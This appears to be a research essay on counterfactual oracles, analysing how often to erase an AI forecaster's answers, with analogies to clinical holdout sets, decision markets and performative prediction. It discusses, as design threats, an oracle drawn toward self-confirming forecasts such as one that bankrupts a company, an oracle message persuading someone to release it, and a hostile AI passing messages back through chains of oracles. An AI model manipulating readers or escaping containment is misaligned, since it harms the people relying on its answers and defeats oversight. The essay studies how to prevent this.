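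In the formula above, Armstrong raises δ to 1% to hide the true erasures among decoys. This would also help with reliance, since users' habits depend on how often answers fail to arrive, whether or not a program scores them. If 1% of answers failed to arrive, the expected erased outcome in the fallback example would be about 88, even if true erasures were one in a million.

But the decoys reduce usefulness almost as much as an erasure rate of 1% would. Scoring them would make more sense for a predictor that has to learn from labels. At an erasure rate of 1 in a million, scoring every deliberate silence would produce about 10,000 times as many labels as scoring only the real erasures, and users wouldn't notice the difference. The two-stage arrangement suits an AI that can already reason about the rare event and needs no examples of it, which is closer to the case Armstrong had in mind. He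 adds that the arrangement can't be used if the rare event is extremely dangerous.

### Labels from an older world

Even if people always reacted to silence the same way, the labels would get older as the rate fell. The average gap between erasures is 1/ε questions. At ten questions a day, that is a hundred days at a rate of 0.1% and almost three years at 0.01%. A question about next year's profit also needs another year before it has a label.

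The age of labels also limits how many are worth using. Suppose that a typical company's profit without a forecast rises by half a million a year, while individual profits keep their standard deviation of 2 million. A simple predictor averages its most recent labels. Averaging more labels smooths out more noise but includes older ones. If erasures are evenly spaced and outcomes arrive at once, the best number of labels to average is about 35 at an erasure rate of 1%, 7 at 0.1% and only 1 at 0.01%. The typical error in estimating the current average profit is then 0.4, 0.9 and 2.4 million, respectively.

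A better predictor would do more than average the existing labels. The operators can include current interest rates or the company's latest accounts in each question, and the predictor can use them to correct for a general rise in profits. But it can't learn from this information how people now respond when an answer is withheld. If a rival oracle has come on the market since the last erasure, users who once fell back on their own analysts would now consult the rival instead, and no existing label would reflect that change.

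These two kinds of ageing don't matter equally to a reader. Outdated information about the economy makes a forecast worse whether it is delivered or erased, because people who receive it live in the same economy as people who don't. Outdated information about how people cope with silence mainly affects the accuracy of erased forecasts. A single label mixes the two, so when an erased forecast turns out wrong, the operators can't tell from the error alone which kind of information was outdated.

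### Planning for a missing answer

People can also decide in advance to respond to an erasure by doing something they would never do otherwise, and ask the oracle to predict the result. In his 2019 post *Contest*, which offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong gives an example in which funders must choose among a million AI safety projects. They commit that if the answer is erased, they will pick two teams at random, fund them for a year and compare their work. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently do better than a random rival.

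The discussion under the post took this further with "erasure insurance", a policy that pays out when an erasure happens. A fair premium is ε times the payout, so $1,000 per question buys a payout of $10,000 at an erasure rate of 10%, $1 million at 0.1% and $1 billion at 1 in a million. The insurer would have to be able to pay, and whoever collects the money would have a strong reason to tamper with the draw. But if the arrangement works, people in the erasure world become richer as erasures become rarer. In the reliance example, people instead become less able to cope as erasures become rarer, so whether E(F | E) rises or falls depends on what they have planned.

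This strangeness is useful for some questions. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong writes that the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle had it report what humans would have achieved if they had done some difficult work. One entry asked for the best posts on a research forum over some future period. Another had people commit to writing, after a week of silence, the most useful message they could send to their past selves. If an insured team would spend a year and a billion dollars on a design, and the oracle predicts that design correctly, the reader gets it without spending the money. It doesn't matter much that the reader's world is different, as long as the design works there too.

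A forecast of ordinary events, however, can mislead if an erasure changes those events. Suppose a hospital ward asks every evening how many patients will deteriorate overnight, and its insurance pays for extra nurses whenever the answer is erased. On average, two patients deteriorate with the extra nurses and five with normal staffing. The oracle correctly answers "two", but that forecast applies only with the extra nurses, so it will falsely reassure a doctor who reads it and keeps normal staffing. The ward could avoid this error by committing to normal staffing after an erasure, but on those nights it would have neither the forecast nor the extra nurses.

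Commenters on *Contest* worried about chains of predictions, in which people who lose one oracle's answer consult another oracle whose answer reflects even later events. If a hostile AI arises at the far end of such a chain, it could write the messages that the oracles pass back. To prevent such chains in the erasure world, one commenter proposed that whenever an answer about events N days ahead is erased, people stop using oracles for N days, with the insurance money compensating clients for the interruption.

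How disruptive this is depends heavily on the erasure rate. Suppose again that an oracle answers ten questions a day and each looks a year ahead. At an erasure rate of 0.1%, it would work for 100 days on average and then be idle for a year, so it would be idle 78% of the time. At 1 in a million, it would be idle less than 0.4% of the time. But an erasure would then happen about once every 274 years, and people who had always had oracles would suddenly have to manage without any for a year.

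## Choosing how often to erase

Each erasure costs people one useful answer and improves all the later ones, so operators have to decide how many answers to give up.

Christiano faced a similar choice in his proposal for a "human in the counterfactual loop", which Arbital hosts. When an autonomous system seeks approval for an action, it first makes a random draw. With a small probability (he suggests 0.001%), it consults a person. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have told it and acts on that prediction. A consultation plays the same role as an erasure, because it is the rare event that the system has to predict and it supplies a label, though it takes up a person's time instead of withholding an answer.

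Christiano would keep the probability above zero so that people stay in practice and the system gets training data. He considers practice a very weak requirement, since it applies per person rather than per machine. If a thousand machines each make a thousand decisions a day, a probability of 0.001% gives one overseer ten cases a day. A sophisticated system might need very little training data, because it can easily predict that someone who asks it to be careful with some boxes will object to a plan to drop them. A weak system may have to consult people regularly, but many similar systems can share the resulting labels.

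### A simple optimum

Suppose the operators expect N questions and a withheld answer costs them c. After n erasures, the predictor's errors cost κ/n for each answer that people read. If n is small compared with N, the total cost is about

C(n) = cn + κN/n

The derivative, c − κN/n², is zero at

n* = √(κN/c)

and dividing by N gives the best erasure rate:

ε* = √(κ/(cN))

With a million questions and c = κ = 1, the operators should erase 1,000 answers, a rate of 0.1%. The withheld answers and the errors then each add 1,000 to the total. Doubling or halving this rate raises the total by only 25%, so rough estimates of κ and c are good enough. Christiano's 0.001% would be the best rate for ten billion questions with the same c and κ, or for a million questions if κ were a ten-thousandth of c.

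This assumes that labels stay useful forever. If they expire after W questions, a predictor with an erasure rate of ε has about εW usable labels at any time, and the cost per question is cε + κ/(εW). The best lasting rate is therefore

ε* = √(κ/(cW))

which is 1% for W = 10,000. The total number of questions no longer matters, so keeping an oracle in service for longer doesn't justify a lower rate. Asking it more questions per day might, if labels go out of date with the calendar, because W is then larger.

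| Erasure rate | Cost of withheld answers | Cost of errors, permanent labels | Total, permanent labels | Total, labels expire after 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 100,010 | 101,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1,000,100 |

(All rows are for a million questions with c = κ = 1. The last figure is rough, because a predictor with one usable label on average will often have none.)

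The formula for permanent labels also assigns every read answer the same error, κ/n, as if the operators had collected all n labels before anyone read anything. If they spread the erasures evenly instead, early readers get worse answers, and the errors add about (κ/ε) · ln(εN) to the total loss. The best constant erasure rate then rises to about 0.26% and the total loss to about 5,600. Sealing the first thousand answers and publishing all the rest would give a lower total loss in theory. But those labels would be collected before anyone relied on the oracle, and people who lose an answer later may behave quite differently.

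An error cost of κ/n is reasonable when the predictor averages noisy outcomes to learn one quantity. If it must learn k unrelated quantities, κ is k times as large and the best rate is √k times as high, so 26 unrelated companies need about five times the rate of one. Pre-training worth n₀ labels reduces the number of erasures needed by n₀. In the example above, a predictor whose pre-training is worth 1,000 labels needs no erasures for learning, so the operators would erase answers only to test it, to notice when the world changes or to keep people in practice.

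The most doubtful assumption is that c stays the same at every erasure rate. In the fallback example from the previous section, the damage from a missing answer was about 19 at a rate of 0.1% but only 0.1 at 10%. Erasing a hundred times as often would therefore roughly halve the total damage, not counting the work of maintaining the fallback. So the curve of overall harm may have more than one low point, and operators who start from a very low rate could miss a better one far above it.

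### Holdout sets in medicine

The closest worked-out version of this calculation comes from medicine. A clinical risk score estimates a patient's chance of some harm. Doctors treat patients with high scores, which prevents some of the harm. If statisticians later refit the score to these patients' records, they will underestimate the danger of the risk factors that prompted treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose refitting the score only to a holdout set, a random group of patients whose doctors don't receive it. Those patients still get ordinary care. For a holdout set of n patients out of N, the total cost is

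ℓ(n) = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose doctor uses a score fitted to n held-out patients. If k₂(n) has the form a + κ/n, this becomes the simple formula above plus a constant, with c = k₁ − a. The best holdout size then grows as √N, so the best share of patients shrinks as the population grows.

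They prove that a single best size exists under four conditions:

1. The cost k₁ does not depend on how many patients are held out.
2. More training data always lowers k₂(n).
3. There is some size M from which the score does better than ordinary care, and below which it does worse.
4. Each additional patient improves the score by less than the one before.

The best size is always larger than M. Under further simplifying assumptions, holdout sets let the excess cost grow as slowly as N^(2/3) when the score is updated often enough to keep up with changes in the population. Keeping an old score, or refitting it to treated patients, makes the excess cost grow at least in proportion to N.

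An oracle is most likely to break the condition on k₁. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a medical version of the problem, in which doctors learn how the score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. They suggest assigning some doctors only to held-out patients, but they aren't very worried, because a lasting change in doctors' behaviour can count as ordinary drift. This reasoning is less convincing for erasures, because the change depends on the erasure rate. An operator who calculates the best rate from today's k₁ will therefore change k₁ by adopting that rate.

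The hardest quantity to estimate is k₂(n), since it describes scores that nobody has fitted yet. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend fitting scores to samples of different sizes from existing data, measuring their errors, and converting errors into costs with the help of a few direct estimates or expert opinion. They offer two algorithms for finding the best size with few such estimates:

- The parametric algorithm assumes that k₂(n) follows a known type of curve, such as a·n^(−b) + c. After each estimate, it chooses the next n that should most narrow the confidence interval for the best size.
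- The emulation algorithm fits a flexible statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the total cost. It tries the n with the largest expected improvement, stops when this improvement falls below a threshold, and returns the cheapest size it has tried.

In simulations, the parametric algorithm was more precise when its assumed curve was right. When the true curve had two low points with a bump between them, the parametric algorithm chose a size between the low points that was far from optimal, while the emulation algorithm found both. The paper advises trusting emulation if the two algorithms disagree. That advice seems to suit oracles too, because reliance can put bumps in the cost curve.

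The main worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to give it only to the women who need it most. The example assumes a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, a new score every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women at highest assessed risk. Out of about 400,000 pregnancies, the parametric algorithm gives a hold-out set of 10,271, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438, and 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia. The emulation algorithm gives a hold-out set of 13,313 and 8,164 expected cases. The hold-out rates are 2.6% and 3.3%, far above anything in Christiano's proposal. The sizes differ by 30% but the expected cases by only eight, so the curve is as flat near its lowest point as the simple formula suggests.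 Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues lacked the original patient data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic data made to resemble it, so the exact sizes shouldn't be relied on heavily.

They also advise erring towards too large a holdout set, and the simple formula supports this. In the example with a million questions, erasing 500 too many adds 167 to the total cost, whereas erasing 500 too few adds 500.

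### The people who go without

The women in the holdout set are put at greater risk for the benefit of later patients. The paper gives two slightly different values for the average risk without a score, 2.35% and 2.2%. With a holdout set of 10,271, this works out to roughly 17 to 32 additional cases of pre-eclampsia among the women held out. That is a small share of 8,172, but a real harm to the women concerned, who are selected at random without being asked for permission.

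*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this can be justified. In an ordinary clinical trial, doctors are uncertain which treatment is better, whereas a holdout set withholds a score they already believe is helpful, in order to keep it helpful for everyone. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the new score would fit the rest of the population less well. Holding out whole hospitals chosen at random gives every patient in a hospital the same care, but care then differs between hospitals.

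Whether Chislett and colleagues would withhold a risk score depends on the score. SPARRA, a Scottish model, predicts emergency hospital admissions over the coming year and gives family doctors a new score each month. They think withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. But they would not withhold alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection, even if the patients consented. In 2024 they described holdout sets as "not yet standard", but they cite a trial in Wales that introduced a risk score to family doctors in randomly ordered stages, so that the doctors still waiting served as a comparison group. Operators of a new oracle could do the same, though the comparison ends once everyone has access.

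If nobody may go without a score, k₁ is infinite in the formula of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues. The best erasure rate is then zero, and everyone has to accept a predictor that can't be properly updated.

### Costly questions and unequal rates

Both missing and wrong answers do more harm when a question is important. If higher stakes multiply both c and κ by ten, the factors cancel in √(κ/(cN)) and the best erasure rate stays the same, though operators will be tempted to choose the lowest rates for their most important questions. Chislett and colleagues make the same observation about medicine, where the patients most at risk without a score are usually also most at risk from an inaccurate one.

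Important questions may even need a higher rate, because they are often rare. If training on labels for one type of question doesn't improve predictions on other types, N should count only questions of that type. With c = κ = 1, a type that comes up a million times needs a rate of 0.1%, and one that comes up a hundred times needs a rate of 10%.

Scoring an answer can also be expensive. In Armstrong's example of choosing between research teams, a label requires funding two teams for a year. sandfort, an entrant in his contest, saw an advantage in how rarely people have to score counterfactual oracles. sandfort proposed asking several oracles in sequence, each of which picks its answer from a small set, and stopping at the first erasure. With 20 oracles, the chance of receiving all 20 answers is 82% at an erasure rate of 1% and 98% at 0.1%. Expensive labels are therefore a reason to erase less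 often on the same questions whose answers nobody can check cheaply in any other way.

If the rates differ between questions, the erased episodes are no longer a fair sample of all questions. Operators can correct for this by weighting each erased episode by 1/ε, where ε is the rate that applied to it (inverse-probability weighting). A question with a rate of 1% enters the sample one time in a hundred and then counts a hundred times, so on average it counts once.

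The correction works on average but makes individual estimates less reliable. Suppose an oracle answers 9,000 routine questions at a rate of 1% and 1,000 urgent ones at 0.1%. The operators can expect 90 routine labels with a weight of 100 each, and a single urgent label with a weight of 1,000. A standard measure of how many equally weighted labels such a sample is worth divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives

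10,000² / (90 × 100² + 1,000²) ≈ 53

so the 91 labels are worth about 53. There is also a 37% chance that no urgent question is erased, in which case the estimate describes only the routine ones. At a rate of zero, no weight can make up for the missing type.

### When the rate depends on the answer

Operators might also want to erase striking answers less often than dull ones, but this would bring back an incentive that the original design removes. In the profit example, an answer of 6 million has an expected score of −4 under erasure, and 10 million has −20. If the operators erase answers above 8 million at a rate of 0.1% and all others at 1%, the expected rewards become −0.04 and −0.02. The oracle now does better with the wrong answer, 10 million, because it is less likely to be scored. Dividing each score by the erasure rate for that answer restores the expected values of −4 and −20.

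The same correction appears in research on decision markets, in which experts predict the results of several possible actions and a decision maker then chooses one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they improved only the prediction for A. The expert can get A hired and collect a reward by pretending that B is incompetent.

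Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make honesty the single best strategy for each prediction if and only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Their simplest rule divides an ordinary strictly proper score by the probability of the action taken. As that probability approaches zero, the market's largest possible payment grows without limit, so a budget sets a minimum probability. If the largest unscaled payment for an action is $1,000 and the budget is $100,000, the decision maker must choose that action with a probability of at least 1%.

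A counterfactual oracle predicts only what happens if its answer is erased, so erasure is the only action that needs a positive probability. Dividing the reward by the erasure rate doesn't change the oracle's incentives if that rate is the same for every answer. The division keeps the expected reward from shrinking as erasures become rarer, but it concentrates that expected reward in a few very large rewards. A learner that adjusts itself in proportion to its reward would then change sharply after each erasure.

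Chen and colleagues admit it is hard to believe that a manager would follow their rule, which sometimes requires hiring the other developer just after learning who is better. Erasures are easier to carry out because the machine makes the draw before anyone reads the answer, so the operators don't know what they are giving up. The operators are more likely to cheat before the draw, by exempting a question, or after it, by asking the question again.

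One method avoids random choices altogether. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, consider a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company can ask a single expert to recommend one and tie the expert's payment to how well the company does. For many kinds of preferences, this makes the honest recommendation the most profitable one. This method is a poor substitute for erasures, though, because an AI rewarded according to what happens after people read its advice has a reason to influence what happens.

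*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that inverse-probability weights require either knowing the probabilities or having an unbiased way to estimate them, and that it is unclear whether such an estimate exists. Operators who set the erasure rate themselves know the probabilities, so they don't have this problem. The paper's alternative score leaves out the variance of the outcome, so a forecaster no longer gains by making the world predictable. It penalises only an estimate of how far the forecast is from the true probability. For each action taken, this estimate needs at least two outcomes that followed the same forecast, which are hard to get when erasures are rare. The alternative also wouldn't make erasures unnecessary in the profit example. The self-confirming forecasts of 0 and 10 million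 would both get a perfect score, so the oracle would only lose its preference for bankruptcy.

### Harmful answers before the first label

One critic of Armstrong's design raised a different objection to very small rates. An oracle that learns from scratch has to try out answers, and at such rates people read nearly all of them. Before it has learned anything, it might by chance produce a message that persuades someone to release it. Others replied that a random string of text has an infinitesimal chance of being such a message, and that the reward does not push the oracle towards one.

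Both sides are right about different answers. If an untrained oracle gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that people read one before the first erasure is

p(1 − ε) / (p(1 − ε) + ε)

or about p/(p + ε) when ε is small. At an erasure rate of 0.1%, a message with a probability of one in a trillion is nothing to worry about. But a harmful answer needn't be an ingenious message. If the untrained oracle in the profit example picks a whole number of millions from 0 to 10 at random, it gives the forecast that bankrupts the company one time in eleven. The chance that investors read this forecast before the first erasure is 45% at a rate of 10% and 99% at 0.1%.

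Another reader suggested pre-training the oracle until it is useful and then relying on erasures to correct for later changes, and the critic agreed that this would work. Pre-training removes most of the blind guessing, but it also weakens the reply about random text, because a system trained on human writing produces fluent sentences and has seen many persuasive ones.

The operators can also seal every answer at first, then seal a smaller share once the errors are acceptable. After ten sealed forecasts, a predictor that averages the profits observed so far would have a standard error of about 0.6 million around the correct 6 million, so a forecast of zero would be practically impossible. Investors would lose those ten forecasts, but forecasts that early would be of little use to them.

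## Predicting erasure worlds without erasures

Builders who very rarely or never erase the oracle's answers can still use records from before the oracle, episodes in which people read its answers, or a causal model in which the erasure is only hypothetical. Each requires an assumption that real erasures would have tested.

### History from before the oracle

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains why historical records are not as good as erased episodes, even though they are plentiful and easy to obtain, and nobody in them read the oracle's answers. No prediction by the oracle changed an outcome in these records, so several different systems would fit them equally well. The systems' predictions would differ only when people started reading them.

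In the profit example, companies earned 6 million on average before anyone had a forecast. At least three kinds of predictor could learn to answer 6 from this history:

- One predicts what the company will earn if nobody sees a forecast. It goes on answering 6 after deployment.
- Another predicts what will actually happen, including the effect of its own answer. It moves to a self-confirming forecast, such as 10 million or 0.
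- A third predicts what will happen when people read some oracle's forecast, but doesn't recognise that oracle as itself. If it expects the other oracle to answer 6, it answers 6.8.

Everitt and colleagues assume something like the first. In their diagram of ordinary supervised learning, the labels arise independently of the system's answers, and the deployed system acts as if this were still true. That seems right for a small network that turns a company's accounts into a number, because nothing in it represents its readers. The assumption is riskier for a system with a detailed model of the world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says that an oracle that doesn't know it exists would be preferable, but that developers probably couldn't censor the training data reliably enough to produce one. The system might infer its own existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can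 make predictions.

Even the first kind of predictor describes a world where people never had an oracle. In the earlier fallback example, if everyone used to have their own forecasting method, a predictor trained on history answers 100. At an erasure rate of 0.1%, that is 19 too high for an erased episode but correct for people who read the answer. This error should matter to a builder who wants to know what happens after an erasure, but it may not matter to one who wants a useful forecast for readers.

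### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Researchers now train language models to forecast by scoring them on large numbers of past events. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Qwen3-32B writes four separate chains of reasoning about each event, each ending in a probability. The training program then scores each chain by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and makes the better ones more likely. Scoring four answers against one outcome is valid only if the outcome would have been the same after any of them. This is true of past events and of erased episodes. In a read episode, people would have seen at most one of the four answers, and that answer may have helped produce the outcome.

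Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. Their model searches the web itself, while filters block anything published after a question's cutoff date. Its reward is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Training improved the match between its probabilities and actual frequencies by 30–40%. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, but the difference is too small to mean much.

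Far more of these labels are available than erasures could provide. *AlphaBet* (2026) includes a comparison model trained on 52,183 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. An oracle with an erasure rate of 0.1% would have to answer about 52 million questions to collect as many labels. But all the recorded resolution dates fall between August 2025 and February 2026, so the labels describe a single period. If the model's errors on these questions had a correlation of only 0.01, the 52,183 labels would be worth about 100 independent ones for estimating its average error, by the earlier formula for correlated outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of the same problem with economic indicators, since a model that learned from a boom may do badly in a recession.

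Older events would cover more conditions, but Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that resolved questions may already appear in a model's pre-training data. A model that remembers the result can answer without searching or reasoning. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* proposes inventing events as one remedy. The developers choose a date when the outcome of a past event was still uncertain, write fictional news articles in which the opposite outcome occurs, and have the model predict from those articles.

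A builder could do the same for erasures by writing stories about days when the forecast failed to arrive. This might teach a model to take the premise seriously. But the writer would invent the outcomes, so the model would learn the writer's beliefs about erasures.

In all this training data, people could see forecasts from other sources, such as Polymarket's prices. That is fine, because an erasure hides only the oracle's answer and leaves the market open. Market prices become a problem once traders start using the oracle, because the prices then reflect its earlier answers and new data no longer comes from a world without an oracle.

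How much this matters depends on how strongly people respond to AI forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that predictions influence outcomes whenever they concern people, citing share prices and climate policy as examples. This claim is too general to tell a builder how large the influence is. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites a more specific case, in which the property company Zillow's price predictions affected house sale prices.

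*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI with a fixed policy predicted their choice. The AI's accuracy rose significantly as people adapted to it always predicting that they would take both boxes, but stayed relatively stable when it always predicted one box. An arbitrary forecast can therefore come to look skilful without any learning by the AI, though a laboratory game doesn't show how far a published forecast would move an election or a share price.

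### What read episodes leave open

Once the oracle is in use, nearly all new data come from episodes in which its forecast was read. To learn from them what would have happened if the forecast had been withheld, a builder has to remove the forecast's effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study a closely related task. A predictor sees the features of a case and publishes a prediction, and the outcome then depends on both the features and the prediction. They want to know what the expected outcome would be for the same case if the prediction had been different.

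If the predictor is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction for the same features, the data provably don't determine the answer without further assumptions, because no two cases have the same features but different predictions.

The toy companies of Armstrong and O'Rourke make the difficulty concrete. They earn 0.7b + 0.6o after a prediction of o, where b is the undisturbed profit, and therefore 1.3b if the predictor always answers b. Now take any number w and consider the rule

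y = (1.3 − w) · b + w · o

When o equals b, this rule gives y = 1.3b for any value of w. The true effect of the prediction is w = 0.6, but w = 0 (the prediction has no effect) and w = 1.3 (it accounts for the entire profit) fit the data equally well.

Suppose b is 6. The builder sees the company earn 7.8 and wants to know what it would have earned in an erased episode.

| What the builder does | Inferred profit |
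|---|---|
| Assumes that the prediction had no effect | 7.8 |
| Uses the true rule for read episodes and sets the prediction to zero | 4.2 |
| Credits the entire profit to the prediction and sets it to zero | 0 |
| Observes an actual erasure | 6 |

The builder who arrives at 4.2 is right about read episodes, since the company would earn exactly that if people read a prediction of zero. But silence differs from a prediction of zero, which people would read as bad news. Under this rule, a prediction of 3 would leave the profit at 6, as silence does, but nothing in the read episodes shows that 3 is the prediction equivalent to silence.

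If a predictor is trained as though its answers had no effect, its errors on erased episodes grow with each retraining. A predictor retrained on the outcome of 7.8 will answer 7.8, after which the company earns 8.88. In the next round the company earns 9.53, and the answers approach the self-confirming value of 10.5, with the remaining distance shrinking by 40% each time. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents a theorem that covers this behaviour. It shows that, under certain conditions on the loss, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The paper compares such points to echo chambers, because the data a model generates there never contradict it. At 10.5 the toy predictor has no error in read episodes but is 4.5 too high for erased ones.

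### Recovering the effect of a forecast

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which a builder can recover the effect of predictions from recorded cases. All three require the builder to have stored the predictions along with the outcomes.

Coarse predictions offer one way to estimate a prediction's effect without erasures. Suppose the toy predictor rounds its answers to the nearest 5. Two companies with almost identical accounts, and undisturbed profits of 7.4 and 7.6, then get predictions of 5 and 10. Their profits differ by 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 5 = 3.14. Because the companies are so similar, the builder can attribute almost all of this difference to the prediction and infer an effect of about 0.6 per unit. This assumes that everything else varies smoothly around the rounding threshold. To apply the estimate to companies far from the threshold, the builder must also assume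 that the effects of the company and the prediction add up.

The effect can also be recovered if the predictions follow a more complicated pattern than the undisturbed outcomes do. If undisturbed profit rises in a straight line with sales but the predictions follow a curve, any curve in the actual profits must come from the predictions. This method again assumes that the effects add up, and it works poorly for oracles. As an oracle gets better at predicting undisturbed profits, its answers become harder to distinguish from them. The method fails completely for a perfect counterfactual oracle, whose answers equal the undisturbed profits.

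Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed this failure in simulations built on census income data. They fitted a simple linear predictor to the incomes, then trained a second model to predict outcomes from people's features and the first predictor's output. The second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, as in the third row of the table. When they switched to a different first predictor, the second model did worse than one that ignored the predictions.

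Randomness in the predictions also works, and it requires no assumption about how effects combine. In the same simulations, with 200,000 cases, a small amount of random noise in the predictions was enough to recover their effect. In the profit example, where a forecast of o million leads to an average profit of 2 + 0.8 × o million, operators could add noise with a standard deviation of 1 million to every forecast. They could then estimate the slope of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1 from about 400 read episodes. Collecting these would take 40 days at ten questions a day and would not require any erasures.

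But this noise produces only forecasts near the usual ones. Extending the fitted line to a forecast of zero gives a profit of 2 million, but a forecast of zero would actually bankrupt the company. Showing no forecast leads to a profit of 6 million, which is far from the line's values at or near zero. Replacing a forecast with a blank screen is a large change, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise against relying on such models for large changes to a predictor. They recommend small steps instead.

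Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, use much stronger randomisation, drawing every prediction uniformly from all the possible ones regardless of the case. They assume that each combination of case and prediction has a fixed probability of leading to the outcome. They show how to use such data to learn a single model that supports near-optimal decisions under many objectives, including accurate forecasting and steering people towards a good result. They make no assumption about how strongly predictions affect outcomes, and the data needed grows only moderately with the number of possible predictions.

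Collecting this data for the profit example would mean publishing random forecasts from 0 to 10 million, which would bankrupt one company in eleven. Withholding an answer does much less damage than publishing a false one. The operators could add a blank to the eleven options, so that one company in twelve gets no forecast. But those cases would be erasures at a rate of 8.3%, and a counterfactual oracle wouldn't need the other eleven options. The assumption of fixed probabilities would also fail for the blank, because people's reaction to a blank depends on how often they see one.

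Both papers leave out spillovers, where a forecast for one case changes the outcome of another. For example, investors who buy shares in a company with a good forecast may sell shares in a company without one.

A more efficient way to use read episodes starts from what people do with the forecast. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast can't influence its target if the target is conditional on everything through which the forecast acts. In their example, policymakers decide whether to impose social distancing after seeing a forecast of Covid-19 cases. Any single forecast of case numbers may then prompt a response that makes it wrong, but a forecast for each of the two policies can be correct.

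Suppose the oracle affects a company only through a bank's decision to lend. Companies earn 7 million on average with a loan and 4.5 million without one. The bank lends to 90% of companies when it reads the forecast and to 60% when it doesn't, so average profits are 6.75 million in read episodes and 6 million in erased ones. Read episodes include plenty of companies with and without loans, so we can use them to estimate the average profit for each group. We then need erasures only to estimate how often the bank lends without reading the forecast. If profits in erased episodes have a standard deviation of 2 million, using 20 erasures this way estimates their average profit as precisely as directly averaging the profits from 53 erasures.

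This works only if the loan decision isn't tied to something else that affects profit. If banks lend to healthier companies, as they usually do, some of the difference between 7 and 4.5 comes from the companies' health. The method also can't cover anything people do only when an answer is missing, such as calling a retired analyst, because episodes where the answer was read contain no examples of it.

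### Erasures that happen only in a model

A builder can also have the predictor predict what would happen if its answer were erased, without actually erasing it. Armstrong's design has a version of this that needs no reward. A sequence predictor receives a history of observations, with a marker wherever an erasure took place, and predicts the next observation as if the marker came next. Comparing this with its prediction without the marker gives an estimate of how much its answer would change events. If no erasure has ever happened, the marker has no learned meaning, but a predictor with a causal model can still predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

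If the erasure rate is zero, no outcome can contradict a prediction about what would happen after an erasure. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every condition that has some chance of occurring, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that have none. A predictor that is never erased can therefore be observationally correct whatever it predicts about erasures.

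Everitt and colleagues represent the counterfactual oracle with a twin network, a diagram containing two copies of the world. The copies share the same background conditions, but people read the answer in just one of them. The reward depends only on the copy where no one reads it.

If the builder knows how each copy works, a twin network can turn a read episode into a label. Suppose a toy company earns 7.8 after a prediction of 6. Subtracting the effect of the prediction, 0.6 · 6, leaves 4.2, and dividing by 0.7 gives the undisturbed profit of 6. But the 0.7 links the two copies, and the builder can't learn it from read episodes alone. A builder who believed it was 0.8 would get 5.25. The same error would affect every label, and collecting more read episodes wouldn't reduce it.

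Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds the imagined erasure into the oracle itself. The design works as follows:

1. In the real world, which Holtman calls the learning world, the oracle can only display text on a screen. It keeps a record of each state of the world, the text it displayed and the state that followed.
2. A learning system turns this record into a function L, which predicts the next state from the current state and the displayed text.
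3. Someone asks a question about the world two time steps ahead, such as what a company's profit will be.
4. The oracle constructs a planning world, a simulation that starts from the current state and uses L to run forward. The people in it always see a blank screen.
5. The oracle finds the answer with the highest expected score when compared with the profit in the simulation.
6. It displays this answer on the real screen, people read it, and what happens next goes into the record.

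Holtman's oracle computes its score in a simulation where the screen is always blank, so unlike Armstrong's, it has an incentive to answer well even if no real answer is ever erased. An answer that would manipulate a reader doesn't raise this score, because nobody in the simulation sees it.

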